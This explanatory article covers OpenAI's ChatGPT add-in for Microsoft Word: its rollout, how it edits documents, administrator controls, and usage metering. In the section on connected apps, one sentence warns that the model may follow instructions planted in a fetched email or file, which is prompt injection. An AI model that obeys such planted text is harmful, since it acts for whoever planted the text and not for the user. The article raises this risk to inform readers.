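# ChatGPT for Microsoft Word: OpenAI's September 2026 add-in

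## What did OpenAI release, and what was new about it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Microsoft Word on 17 September 2026. It runs the chatbot in a panel beside an open Word document. It comes in the same add-in that had already brought ChatGPT to Excel and PowerPoint, and it works with every kind of ChatGPT account, including the free one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list four uses: drafting from notes, summarising a document, revising selected text, and adjusting headings and formatting.

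OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Word*, gives a fuller list of uses. ChatGPT can draft a memo, proposal or report from notes or source text that the user pastes in, write an executive summary, revise a section for a different audience, and format a document, including its numbering and the order of its content. The page also lists one use that the announcement doesn't mention, which is checking a draft for unclear language or inconsistent terminology. Users can also ask questions about the open document. The sample prompts are mostly for office tasks, such as shortening a section for executives while keeping the facts and defined terms, or turning notes into a client memo.

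The add-in was new in letting people with a ChatGPT account have ChatGPT work on the document already open in Word, without copying text back and forth between two windows. ChatGPT could already do most of what the add-in offered. In June 2026 OpenAI had given its web version a full-screen editor for essays and reports, and in July it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft 365 Copilot could also already draft, rewrite, summarise and answer questions in Word, as TechRadar's *Copilot worked best when I knew what I wanted* pointed out. Copilot's preferred model is itself made by OpenAI (*GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, OpenAI, 2026).

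### Add-ins, plans and tokens

An add-in is a small web application from an outside developer that runs inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint. It doesn't appear in Word until the user or an administrator installs it. OpenAI tells users to install the ChatGPT add-in from Microsoft Marketplace, the store where users get add-ins, then open Word, choose ChatGPT from the ribbon (the strip of commands along the top of the window) and sign in with a ChatGPT account. The chatbot then appears in a sidebar beside the document.

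According to OpenAI's store listing, *ChatGPT*, one installation works in all three Microsoft programs, so someone who already has the add-in for Excel does not need a second one for Word. The add-in can read and change the user's document and send data over the internet, according to the same listing.

Every ChatGPT plan, or account level, includes the Word add-in, but the plan limits how much a person can do with it. Individuals choose among Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Organisations buy Business, Enterprise or Edu, and OpenAI also has accounts for schools, listed as K-12. Plus cost $20 a month in April 2026, and by the end of September OpenAI sold Pro in tiers of $100, $200 and $500 a month.

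OpenAI measures that use in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens. OpenAI counts both the text the model takes in and the text it produces, so a one-line question can use thousands of tokens if the model has to read a long report to answer it. On plans with a shared usage allowance, use in Word counts toward the same allowance as other premium features and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

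### From Excel to Word in six months

OpenAI started with spreadsheets. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), published on 5 March, announced a beta, or public test version, of ChatGPT for Excel. The beta ran on GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and was aimed at finance. OpenAI launched it together with links to data suppliers such as Moody's and Dow Jones Factiva. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on its internal investment-banking benchmark, up from 43.7% for GPT-5. That benchmark tests tasks such as building a three-statement financial model, not editing prose, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure when it announced the Word version. eWeek's *ChatGPT Comes to Excel as OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.4-Powered Spreadsheet Tools* (2026), a trade-press report published the next day, describes the appeal more simply, saying that users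 describe the spreadsheet they want in plain language instead of writing the formulas by hand.

The Excel beta was not available to free users. OpenAI offered it worldwide to Business, Enterprise, Edu, teachers' and K-12 accounts, and to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the European Union. In Enterprise, Edu and teachers' workspaces (organisations' shared ChatGPT accounts), it was off until an administrator turned it on. OpenAI has since added dated updates to the post, so the wording of the plan list may have changed since 5 March. But the list doesn't include Free or Go, and OpenAI presented availability on all plans as new in its 5 May update.

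OpenAI next released a beta of ChatGPT for Google Sheets, on 22 April, and added support for skills and connected apps to both the Excel and Sheets versions. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a repeated task. A connected app is an outside service, such as SharePoint or Dropbox, from which ChatGPT can fetch information with the user's permission. The Sheets version has remained a separate product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, users get it from Google's store rather than Microsoft's, so installing the Word add-in does not also install ChatGPT in Google Sheets.

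On 5 May 2026, OpenAI moved the Excel and Sheets versions out of beta, made them available worldwide and opened them to Free and Go users, with limited usage. This is the change most relevant to the later confusion about free access. Plus and Pro subscribers drew on the same limits as for Codex and could buy more use if they ran out. By then, both versions ran on GPT-5.5.

The PowerPoint version followed on 21 May, again as a beta, but this time free users had access from the first day. Thurrott (2026), a technology news site, described it as open to free and paid users, and Engadget's *You can now add ChatGPT to PowerPoint* also included the free tier among those who could start immediately. Thurrott's writer added that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT was not yet available in Word. On 6 July OpenAI announced that the PowerPoint version was generally available on the Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Business,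 Enterprise, Edu and K-12 plans.

Word was the last of the three Microsoft programs to get the ChatGPT add-in, and the only one for which OpenAI announced no beta. The Excel version had spent two months in public testing and the PowerPoint version about six and a half weeks. The store listing already labeled the Word version "generally available" two days before the announcement. Much of the shared add-in (signing in, the sidebar, the connected apps) had been in use since the spring, but the part that edits Word documents had no public trial period, though OpenAI may have tested it privately.

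### What the September release extended

The July and September texts of OpenAI's *ChatGPT* store listing both survive, so readers can compare them to see what changed. The July version is dated 6 July 2026, the day ChatGPT for PowerPoint left beta. OpenAI updated the listing on 15 September, two days before it announced ChatGPT for Word.

| | Listing of 6 July 2026 | Listing of 15 September 2026 |
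|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.0.0.0 | 2.0.0.1 |
| Microsoft programs | Excel, PowerPoint | Excel, PowerPoint, Word |
| Status | Generally available | Generally available |
| Plans for individuals | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Free, Go, Plus, Pro |
| Plans for organisations | Business, Enterprise, Edu, K-12 | Business, Enterprise, Edu, K-12 |
| Tasks listed for Word | None | Eight |
| Invitation to start for free | No | Yes |

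The eight Word tasks go a little beyond those on the help page. They include adding tables, charts and footnotes "when supported", and adapting text for tone and level of detail as well as audience. OpenAI also promises skills and connected apps in Word, as in the other two programs. It added to the limitations section that skills a user has saved in ChatGPT do not automatically carry over to the add-in. Elsewhere OpenAI kept the July wording, even where the addition of Word had made it incomplete. The warning about unintended edits still mentions changes "in spreadsheets and presentations" but not in documents.

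The rows for plans are identical, and they show that free access to the add-in began before September. Free users had been able to use it in Excel since 5 May and in PowerPoint since 21 May, and OpenAI listed Free and Go for both programs in July. Some coverage of the launch left this unclear. *ChatGPT débarque dans Microsoft Word*, from the French technology site Clubic, says that OpenAI had extended to Word an add-in already available in Excel and PowerPoint, "désormais accessible à tous les comptes, y compris gratuits" (now open to all accounts, free ones included). A reader could easily take this to mean that free users got the whole add-in in September.

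The mistaken idea that free access was new in September may have come from the Excel add-in's history. The first Excel beta, launched in March, excluded Free users, so anyone who missed the May update could have mistaken free access for a new feature. The September listing also added a line near the top inviting people to get started for free, but the list of eligible plans did not change. TechRadar avoided the mistake by applying the claim only to Word, reporting that the Word version works across ChatGPT's plans, including Free.

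In September, OpenAI added Word for users on all plans, from Free to Enterprise, increasing the number of supported programs from two to three. Enterprise users' access goes through their organisation's administrators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) include a separate announcement from the same date, which says that Word access would be on by default from 1 October.

OpenAI has announced little about the add-in since. Its general release notes have no further entry on Word up to 30 October 2026, and the Enterprise and Edu notes have none up to 26 October. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), OpenAI's partly Filipino edition of the notes, has entries for 10 to 13 November that cover matters such as a payment wallet, a hub for businesses and the retirement of older voice modes. In mid-November the store still offered version 2.0.0.1. The add-in may have changed even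 so. It is a web application, so OpenAI can change much of its behaviour from its own servers without issuing a new version through the store. Small changes may also never get a release note.

OpenAI also added document tools to ChatGPT itself in the same weeks. On 29 September it introduced Pages, which several people can write and edit together with ChatGPT's help, and on 16 October it added Slides, a presentation editor that can export to PowerPoint. On 29 October it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 Pro plans, which may have indirectly affected Word users because the Word add-in shares an allowance with Codex.

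## How does the add-in read and change a Word document?

The ChatGPT sidebar contains a web page whose code copies text from the document, sends it to OpenAI's model and writes the model's edits back into the file. Microsoft decides what any add-in may do inside a Word document and describes this in detail in its developer documentation. OpenAI explains what users can ask for and where the add-in falls short, but has published little about how it works internally, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps.

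### One request, step by step

Installing the add-in puts little on the user's computer. According to Microsoft's *Office Add-ins platform overview*, an add-in consists of a manifest and a web application that stays on the developer's server. The manifest is a small file that lists the add-in's name, version, buttons and permissions. Word reads it and adds a ChatGPT button to the ribbon. Clicking the button loads OpenAI's web page into the sidebar. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the add-in needs an internet connection.

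The add-in's page runs in an embedded browser in desktop Word and in a frame within the Word page in Word on the web, as Microsoft explains in its notes on browser support. The page sends commands through a programming interface, the set of operations that Microsoft allows add-ins to use, and Microsoft's software translates them into Word's own operations. The page can't open the document directly. It runs in a separate process from Word and must use an encrypted connection to its servers, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins*.

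The user then signs in with a ChatGPT account and, if they belong to an organisation, chooses its workspace. On a desktop computer, signing in may open a separate browser window, because Word opens pages outside the add-in's own domain there unless the manifest lists their domains.

The add-in also needs permission to use the document. Microsoft has five permission levels for add-ins in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The lowest lets an add-in store its own settings but not read the document. Two levels allow reading, one allows writing without reading, and the highest allows both. ChatGPT reads and changes documents, so the add-in almost certainly has the highest level, which gives it access to every Word-specific command. None of the five levels confines an add-in to selected text, so selecting a paragraph tells ChatGPT what to work on but doesn't stop the add-in from reading the rest of the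 document.

For a specific edit, OpenAI advises users to select the text, describe the change and mention anything that should stay the same. In Word's interface, any continuous stretch of a document, from one word to a whole chapter, is a "range", and Microsoft's *Word.Range class* lists what an add-in can do with one. To read the selection, the add-in's code gets the selected range, queues a request for its text, and issues a command called sync, which makes Word carry out everything in the queue. The code can request plain text, HTML (the markup of web pages) or Office Open XML (OOXML), the markup in which Word stores its documents. It can also get the range's paragraphs, tables, lists, footnotes and comments.

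Next, the add-in sends the request and some of the document's text to the model. OpenAI has not said how much text the add-in sends. In its Excel instructions, OpenAI says ChatGPT processes "relevant spreadsheet context" along with the prompt. For Word, it says only that usage depends partly on the size of the document. The model needs most of the text to write an executive summary. To revise one paragraph, the add-in might send only that paragraph, send the whole document, or start with the paragraph and send more if the model needs it.

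The model's reply either appears in the sidebar, for example as an answer to a question, or becomes an edit to the document. The model can't edit the file itself, so the add-in's code has to turn the reply into commands such as inserting a paragraph, adding a table, applying a heading style or deleting a range of text. The code can also search for a phrase and change only the places where it occurs.

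These commands cover most of the Word tasks that OpenAI advertises, but not charts. Microsoft lists commands for inserting pictures, shapes and tables into a range, but none for charts. An add-in could supply a chart as OOXML, or as a picture that the user can't edit as a chart. This may be why OpenAI promises charts in Word only "when supported".

### Tracked changes, approval and undo

OpenAI does not document whether ChatGPT's edits appear as tracked changes, the marked-up revisions that an author can accept or reject one at a time. Neither its help page for Word nor its store listing, both from September 2026, mentions tracked changes. The safest assumption is that the edits go straight into the text.

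Users can turn on Track Changes themselves before making a request, under Tracking on the Review tab (Microsoft, *Track changes in Word*). Word then strikes through deletions and underlines additions, and the user can accept or reject each change. Word should mark an add-in's edits the same way as anyone else's, but this is an inference, so it's worth testing on one sentence first. Word can track everyone's changes or only the user's own, according to Microsoft's *Word.ChangeTrackingMode enum*. Tracking everyone's is safer because then it doesn't matter whose name Word attaches to the add-in's edits.

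Even with tracking on, the changes may be hard to review. If the add-in replaces a whole section in one step, Word may show one long deletion followed by one long insertion, and the author has to compare the two versions by eye. Smaller edits would leave clearer markup. The Word interface would also allow OpenAI to offer a mode that makes every edit as a tracked change, since Anthropic, a rival AI company, documents such a mode for its own Word add-in.

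Documents that already contain tracked changes need extra care. Microsoft's *Word.TrackedChange class* lets an add-in read the author, date and type of each change, and accept or reject it. An add-in with full permission could accept or reject a colleague's pending revisions, although OpenAI doesn't list this among the add-in's tasks. An add-in can also read the text as it stood before or after the revisions, and if it uses the wrong version, the model may work from sentences that a colleague has marked for deletion. Resolving the pending changes before using the add-in avoids both problems.

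OpenAI documents no setting that makes ChatGPT wait for approval before it edits. According to the store listing, users can ask for something and "then review and refine the result in your file", which suggests that ChatGPT edits before the user reviews. For larger changes, OpenAI recommends first asking ChatGPT to suggest an outline or explain its proposed edits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* gives a sample prompt that asks which slides ChatGPT would change and why. A Word user could write, "Before editing, list the paragraphs you would change and why, then wait for my answer." This will often work, but the add-in still has permission to edit, and the model may misread the request. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can change content the user meant to keep, or delete content if a request is unclear.

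Word's Undo command probably reverses most of ChatGPT's edits, but one press may not be enough. In the forum post *Implement some kind of UndoRecord class in office-js for Office Word*, asokolov (2021), a developer of Word add-ins, asked Microsoft for a way to undo several changes with one click. Yun Wang of Microsoft replied in October 2024 that Word groups the operations between one sync and the next, and that the user can undo each group. According to a follow-up in the thread, some tasks need several syncs, so the user has to press Undo several times to reverse what looked like a single action. OpenAI hasn't said how many syncs its add-in uses for an edit.

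Undo may be less reliable in the browser version of Word. In the forum question *Web Word not allow undo when the OOXML is set*, Grill reported trouble undoing a change after an add-in had inserted OOXML. A moderator replied in January 2026 and suggested that Word on the web might handle document updates differently from desktop Word. This is one developer's report about a different add-in, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

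OpenAI advises saving a copy of important work before making substantial changes. The copy protects the original however many steps the edit took. Users can also run Word's Compare command on the two files to find changes that Word didn't track.

### A worked example: shortening part of a proposal

Suppose a consultancy has written a twelve-page proposal of about 6,000 words. Section 1 defines the terms Services, Deliverables and Acceptance Date. Section 4 covers scope and fees in two pages, with six numbered clauses, a table of fees and a footnote about tax. The user selects section 4 and enters one of OpenAI's sample prompts: "Shorten this section for an executive audience. Keep the facts and defined terms."

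The model needs section 4, which is about 1,000 words or 1,300 tokens, and the definitions from section 1, which the user hasn't selected. Suppose a clause in section 4 makes 40% of the fee payable within 30 days of the Acceptance Date, which section 1 defines as the day the client approves the work in writing. A model given only section 4 might shorten the clause to "40% is due within 30 days of delivery", which would change the payment date. A good model would probably keep the phrase because its capital letters suggest a special meaning, but only the definition shows how replacing it would affect when the money is due.

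Clauses elsewhere may also depend on the selected text. If section 7 refers to clause 4.5 and the model merges clauses 4.4 and 4.5, section 7 will point to the wrong clause or to none. The model can avoid this only if it also receives section 7. Sending the whole proposal would take about 8,000 tokens, roughly six times as many as section 4 alone, and would use more of the plan's allowance.

OpenAI hasn't said how much surrounding text the add-in sends, so it is safer to put whatever matters for the edit in the prompt. A fuller prompt might read: "Shorten section 4 to about one page for executives. Use Services, Deliverables and Acceptance Date exactly as section 1 defines them. Do not change the fee table, the footnote, any amount or date, or the clause numbers." The user can also paste the definitions into the prompt to make sure the model has them.

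How much formatting survives depends on the form in which the add-in reads the section and writes it back. Microsoft says the HTML version of a range matches the document's formatting closely but not exactly, and can differ between Windows, Mac and the web. Microsoft's *Understand when and how to use Office Open XML* warns that inserting HTML can limit formatting and positioning, whereas OOXML can carry almost anything a user could add to a Word document. The last column of the table applies this to the proposal.

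| Form of the text | What it carries | What could go wrong in section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words | Bold type, the footnote and automatic clause numbers may disappear |
| HTML | Most of the formatting, approximately | Numbering, spacing or the layout of the fee table may shift |
| OOXML | Almost everything that Word can store | The markup is long, and a mistake in it could damage the layout or make the insertion fail |

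Clause numbers are easy to lose because Word generates them from each paragraph's settings rather than storing them in the typed text. If the add-in deletes all six paragraphs and inserts a single block of plain text, the numbers may vanish or restart from 1. The footnote is also at risk because its mark is attached to a particular place in the text, and deleting that place deletes the footnote.

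The add-in could avoid much of this damage by editing one paragraph at a time and leaving the table alone. Word's interface lets an add-in get each paragraph separately and replace the words within it. OpenAI hasn't said whether its add-in works this way, or which form of the text it uses. It says that complex formatting, tables and charts may need manual adjustment.

After the edit, the user should compare every amount and date with the saved copy. Searching for each defined term will show whether it is still there, but someone has to read the clauses to check that their meaning hasn't changed. The user should also check the clause numbers and any cross-references to them, which may keep showing old numbers until the user refreshes them in Word.

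### Files, conversations and memory

The add-in works with the open document and can't use other files on the user's computer. If the consultancy's standard terms are in a separate Word file on the same laptop, ChatGPT can't consult them while it edits the proposal. OpenAI tells users to paste the relevant text into the prompt instead. In Excel, users can also have Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app work on an open workbook through the add-in, using local files they provide. OpenAI said in its July 2026 instructions that this was available only for Excel. It also says there that ChatGPT can search the web from Excel, but doesn't say the same of Word.

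Conversations in the add-in are separate from the user's ordinary ChatGPT history. Someone who planned the proposal with ChatGPT on the web can't continue that conversation in Word and has to paste in whatever is still useful. Conversations in Word don't appear in the ordinary history either.

TechRadar's reviewer notes that the add-in can't use ChatGPT's memory, the facts about a user that it keeps between conversations. A user who has told ChatGPT to write in British English and avoid bullet points, for example, has to repeat those preferences in the prompt or find a skill that includes them.

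### Skills, plugins and connected apps

On its Word help page, OpenAI suggests using skills for memo drafting, formatting and contract review, but also says that ChatGPT skills do not carry over to the add-in. Both statements can be true if the add-in has its own skills, separate from those a user has saved in ChatGPT.

The Excel version fits this explanation. It comes with built-in skills for financial modelling and for formatting corporate finance documents, which users call up with the + button or by typing @ in the prompt. OpenAI gives the same instructions for PowerPoint, so the Word version probably works similarly. However, OpenAI hasn't named any built-in skills for Word or explained how to create one there. In the store listing, OpenAI says only that skills don't carry over "automatically", so users might be able to add one by hand. In the meantime, someone with a saved skill for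 reviewing contracts can copy its instructions into the sidebar as an ordinary prompt.

Plugins, which are packages that can combine skills, connected apps and other functions, don't work in Word, according to the help page. OpenAI supports them in PowerPoint to some extent, depending on the user's plan and workspace. Their absence from Word may become more noticeable, because on 11 September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build for particular purposes, and to move them to plugins. A team with a custom GPT for writing proposals could convert it to a plugin and still be unable to use it in Word. The plugin's skills and connected apps may still be available there separately, since Word supports both.

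The connected apps that OpenAI names for Word include Outlook, Google Workspace, SharePoint and Dropbox. A user could ask ChatGPT to check the proposal's timetable against a project plan on SharePoint, or to make sure that section 4 answers the questions in a client's email. ChatGPT can't read local files, such as the standard terms on the laptop's disk, but it may be able to fetch a copy through the Dropbox app.

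Unlike skills and memory, apps can carry over from a user's ChatGPT account to the add-in, at least in Excel. OpenAI says this depends on the administrator's settings and the user's access to the data. It also tells developers to label their apps' Excel tools as read-only and non-destructive, and warns that tools without labels may not appear. Under this rule, an Outlook app could look up an email but not send or delete one. OpenAI hasn't published the same rule for Word, though it describes the apps there only as bringing in information.

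The apps a Word user sees depend on the plan, the workspace's settings and the user's permissions in the connected service. Each connected source also adds a risk of prompt injection, because the model may follow instructions that someone has planted in a fetched email or file.

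## Who can use it, and who can switch it off?

Anyone with a free or paid ChatGPT account can use ChatGPT in Word if their copy of Word accepts add-ins from Microsoft Marketplace. To use it with an employer's ChatGPT workspace, an employee also needs permission from the workspace administrator and the organisation's Microsoft 365 administrator.

### Which versions of Word work

OpenAI hasn't published a list of supported Word versions, so Microsoft's general rules for add-ins are the best guide. According to Microsoft's *Deploy and manage Office Add-ins through the integrated apps portal*, these add-ins run on Windows, Mac and iPad, and in a browser. Microsoft sets minimum versions only for add-ins that an administrator installs for employees.

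| Device | The user installs it | An administrator installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Yes | Version 1704 or later |
| Mac | Yes | Version 15.34 or later |
| Web browser | Yes | Yes |
| iPad | Microsoft supports add-ins, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that ChatGPT works | No |
| Phone | Microsoft mentions only Outlook add-ins | No |

Both minimum versions date from 2017, so most subscribers have something newer. An add-in can also require features that older copies of Word lack, so a copy that accepts other add-ins may still not offer ChatGPT. Anyone with such a copy can try Word on the web, which Microsoft offers free with a personal account. According to OpenAI's store listing, the add-in works with personal, work and school Microsoft accounts.

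### Two switches, four combinations

The workspace administrator decides whether members can use the workspace from Word, the Microsoft 365 administrator decides whether the add-in can appear in Word, and neither can override the other.

| ChatGPT workspace | Microsoft 365 | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Word on | Add-in allowed | ChatGPT opens from the ribbon, and the employee can sign in and choose the workspace |
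| Word on | Add-in blocked | ChatGPT doesn't appear in Word |
| Word off | Add-in allowed | ChatGPT opens, but the employee can't use the organisation's workspace |
| Word off | Add-in blocked | ChatGPT doesn't appear in Word |

The table is based on OpenAI's troubleshooting answers. OpenAI hasn't published the message that an employee sees in the third case. The second and fourth cases look the same to the employee. In the fourth, even if the employee persuades the Microsoft 365 administrator to allow the add-in, the workspace setting will still block it.

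Cedarville University's help-desk page for the same add-in, *ChatGPT - Integration to Excel and PowerPoint*, has a similar rule of thumb. If ChatGPT isn't listed, a Microsoft 365 restriction may be the cause. If it opens but won't sign in, the places to check are the ChatGPT account and the organisation's sign-in system.

The Microsoft 365 administrator can control access in two main ways. The first is a setting that controls whether employees can install add-ins from the store themselves. It covers all add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so it can't block ChatGPT alone. Schools and universities have separate options based on whether someone is staff or a student, and whether a student is an adult. The second way is to install chosen add-ins for employees. This works even when the store setting is off, so an organisation can close the store and supply only the add-ins it has approved.

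### Installing the add-in for a whole organisation

An administrator installs ChatGPT for employees from Integrated apps in the Microsoft 365 admin centre by selecting the add-in, choosing who will get it and accepting its permissions. The administrator can give it to the entire organisation, to particular people or groups, or only to themselves for testing. Microsoft recommends groups because people automatically get the add-in when they join and lose it when they leave the group. The add-in can take up to 24 hours to appear.

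If an organisation has no access to the store, the administrator can upload the add-in's manifest instead. The administrator downloads this file, which OpenAI supplies with its Excel instructions, selects "Upload custom apps" under Integrated apps, uploads the file and assigns it to users. OpenAI describes the same procedure for PowerPoint. It doesn't mention this method on its Word page, but the three programs share one add-in, so a current copy of the file should cover Word. Anthropic also recommends uploading a manifest when the store is off, and warns that its own add-in can take up to 72 hours to appear.

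The installation method also affects updates. When a developer changes the manifest of a Marketplace add-in, employees get the new version the next time they open the program, without the administrator doing anything. If the administrator uploaded the manifest file instead, they have to upload the new one. The manifest lists the programs in which an add-in runs, so a company that installed ChatGPT for Excel from Marketplace in June probably received the Word version automatically in September. A company that uploaded the June file would not have had ChatGPT in Word until someone replaced the file.

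Organisations can install add-ins centrally only if their employees have an eligible subscription and an active mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft 365 Apps for Business doesn't qualify because it includes Word but no Exchange Online mailbox.

### Permissions for particular roles

Large organisations that want ChatGPT in Word for only some employees can use role-based access control. A workspace owner creates roles, assigns them to people or groups, and decides which features each role includes. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists these controls as available for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers workspaces, but does not list Business.

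For many features, a role can be set to On, which grants access, Off, which withholds it, or Default, which follows the setting for the whole workspace. A person with several roles has access if any of them grants it.

This makes it easy to give access by mistake. Suppose a consultancy turns Word on for its workspace but sets it to Off in the trainee role to exclude trainees. One trainee also has the proposals team's role, which is set to Default and so follows the workspace setting. That trainee can still use Word. To exclude trainees reliably, the owner could turn Word off for the workspace and on only in the roles that need it, as long as no trainee has one of those roles. Changes can take up to five minutes to apply.

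The example assumes that Word has its own three-way permission. OpenAI documents a role permission for Excel and Google Sheets and says PowerPoint may need one. On its Word page, however, it mentions only an on/off control in the admin console.

### When sign-in fails

Many organisations use single sign-on, which lets employees log in to outside services with their work account. Logging in to the ChatGPT add-in this way sometimes produces the message "This add-in could not be started". OpenAI documents the problem for Excel, but Word uses the same add-in and could have it too.

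The usual cause is that the organisation's login system, after checking the employee's identity, sends them back to a web address that OpenAI has since replaced. A browser can usually follow the redirect to the new address, but the add-in on Windows may not be able to, so an employee may be able to sign in to ChatGPT on the web but not in Word.

To correct the address, an administrator has to copy the current one (the "ACS URL") from the single sign-on page of OpenAI's admin portal into the organisation's login system and make it the default. Restarting the add-in won't correct it.

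### The change of 1 October

OpenAI announced the Word version on 17 September and told organisations that access would be on by default from 1 October. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT for Word Turns On by Default October 1* (2026), a trade blog's guide for administrators, noted that OpenAI hadn't said in the announcement what the default was before that date, or whether a workspace that had already turned Word off would keep that setting. The guide advised administrators to check again on 1 October.

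OpenAI doesn't seem to have filled either gap since. Its Word help page gives only the date, and its Enterprise and Edu release notes up to 26 October don't mention the subject again. The best evidence is how OpenAI has handled similar launches.

The Word add-in was probably off by default at first, at least for Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI launched the Excel beta that way for Enterprise. When ChatGPT Work launched on 9 July, Enterprise and Edu workspaces had a two-week preview on web and mobile with the feature off, and administrators could opt out before it came on automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. The new default for Word also came exactly two weeks after the add-in was announced. The earlier default for Business is less certain, because OpenAI has launched some Business features already switched on, such as workspace agents in April.

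A deliberate "off" setting probably also survived, since opting out of Work during the preview would otherwise have been pointless. For connected apps, OpenAI says the defaults for new Enterprise and Edu workspaces don't change existing settings, but it made no such promise about Word. Microsoft used a similar schedule in July for the OpenAI-operated models in Copilot. itelio's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, which reproduces Microsoft's notice, says the setting was initially off and would turn on automatically for eligible customers who took no action before 24 July.

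These precedents don't help an administrator who looked in September, found the Word add-in already off and left it alone. OpenAI may not have counted that as a choice, in which case the add-in would have turned on in October. Administrators who want it off should check the setting now.

### Should it be on by default?

Turning the Word add-in on by default lets employees use a feature included in their plan without waiting for an administrator to find the setting. This helps small companies, which may have nobody whose job it is to look. The Microsoft 365 administrator can still block the add-in. OpenAI also advises administrators to review feature permissions regularly as new functions arrive, so it expects them to keep up with changes like this one.

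But the default can also let employees use unreviewed software on contracts and personnel letters. Two weeks is short for a legal or security review, and an administrator who doesn't read release notes could miss the date. The Microsoft 365 control offers less protection than it appears to, because a company that allowed the add-in for Excel has probably allowed it for Word too. If the company installed the add-in from Marketplace, the Word version could have reached employees without either administrator doing anything. A company might reasonably approve ChatGPT for budgets but not for documents covered by a client's confidentiality terms.

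The default is convenient and easy to reverse for a small firm where one person runs both systems. An organisation with a formal review process would be safer leaving the add-in off until the review is finished, and turning it on afterwards takes only a few minutes.

### Personal accounts on work documents

An employer's workspace settings don't apply if an employee opens a client's proposal in Word and signs in to the sidebar with a personal ChatGPT account. Turning Word off in the workspace could encourage employees to do this, because the add-in still opens and a personal account may be the only one that works. People who belong to several workspaces can switch between them, and OpenAI says this includes a personal workspace if they still have one.

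Cedarville University tells people who can't sign in to check that Office and ChatGPT use the same account, which might suggest that mixing work and personal accounts fails. OpenAI lists no such requirement, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a mix failing.

The Microsoft 365 administrator can prevent this by blocking the add-in for the employee's work account. A company with no ChatGPT workspace has only this one of the two controls. The block also stops employees from using an approved workspace in Word, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying text into ChatGPT in a browser. An employee might also get around it by opening the file in a copy of Word signed in to a personal Microsoft account.

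An Enterprise customer can try to block personal workspaces on its network while allowing its own, using a method described in OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The company's network equipment adds a line to each request sent to chatgpt.com, listing the workspaces that employees may use. ChatGPT then hides the others, including personal ones. Someone with no permitted workspace gets an error. Microsoft sells a network service that can add this line, according to *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

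OpenAI doesn't say whether this works in the Word add-in. It should work if the add-in sends its requests to chatgpt.com through the company's network. But the company's equipment has to decrypt the traffic to add the line, and a laptop at home may bypass that equipment. An administrator can test it by trying to sign in to the add-in with a personal account on a work computer, once in the office and once elsewhere.

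Enterprise and Edu customers can also reduce the number of personal workspaces linked to work email addresses. If an organisation has verified that it owns its email domain, users whom OpenAI requires to migrate must move or deactivate their personal workspace before they can use the organisation's. Since 23 October they have had seven days to prepare, according to OpenAI's release notes. This doesn't affect accounts that employees opened with a private email address.

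Administrators can add a rule against personal accounts to the workspace's AI policy, which ChatGPT shows to members every 30 days and whenever the text changes, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*. But this notice is tied to the workspace, so an employee who uses only a personal account in Word is unlikely to see it.

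## How is use metered, and what does a task cost?

OpenAI meters ChatGPT in Word by the token, at the rates developers pay to use the same models in their own software through its API. There is no fixed price per document or request.

Each model has three rates. The input rate covers the text the model takes in, including the prompt, whatever part of the document the add-in sends and anything a connected app fetches. The output rate covers the text the model produces. The cached input rate covers text from a recent request that OpenAI's servers can reuse without processing it all again. Cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input on every model available in Word.

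Most people won't see a price next to each request. For Free users, tokens only affect how soon they reach a limit. Plus subscribers and small companies may pay for extra use with credits, and some large companies get a bill in US dollars.

### Limits, credits and bills

| Plan | What covers use in Word first | What happens when that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | An included allowance | The user waits, or buys credits if OpenAI offers them to that account |
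| Plus, Pro | An allowance shared with Codex and other features | The user waits or spends credits |
| Business | A limit for each seat | The workspace's shared credits, if it has bought any |
| Enterprise and Edu, billed in credits | A pool of credits bought under the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Enterprise, billed in dollars | A bill for the tokens used | Nothing runs out, unless an administrator has set a budget |

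On Plus and Pro, Word shares a usage allowance with Codex, ChatGPT Work, Excel and PowerPoint, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, so using Codex leaves less for Word. Subscribers can also let other companies' apps use the allowance. OpenAI's rate cards mention both five-hour and weekly limits, so a heavy user might have to wait a few hours or several days.

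OpenAI uses credits only after the allowance runs out, but it can then spend them without asking. OpenAI warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step in Work or Codex, and it is safest to assume the same of Word. Subscribers can limit spending by buying a small number of credits and leaving automatic reload off. With reload on, OpenAI charges the saved payment method whenever the balance falls below a minimum the user has chosen. In OpenAI's example, a user with 40 credits left, a minimum of 100 and a target of 500 buys 460 credits. A monthly maximum can limit these purchases. Credits expire 12 months after purchase (180 days for those bought in Japan after 13 November 2026), and OpenAI doesn't normally refund them.

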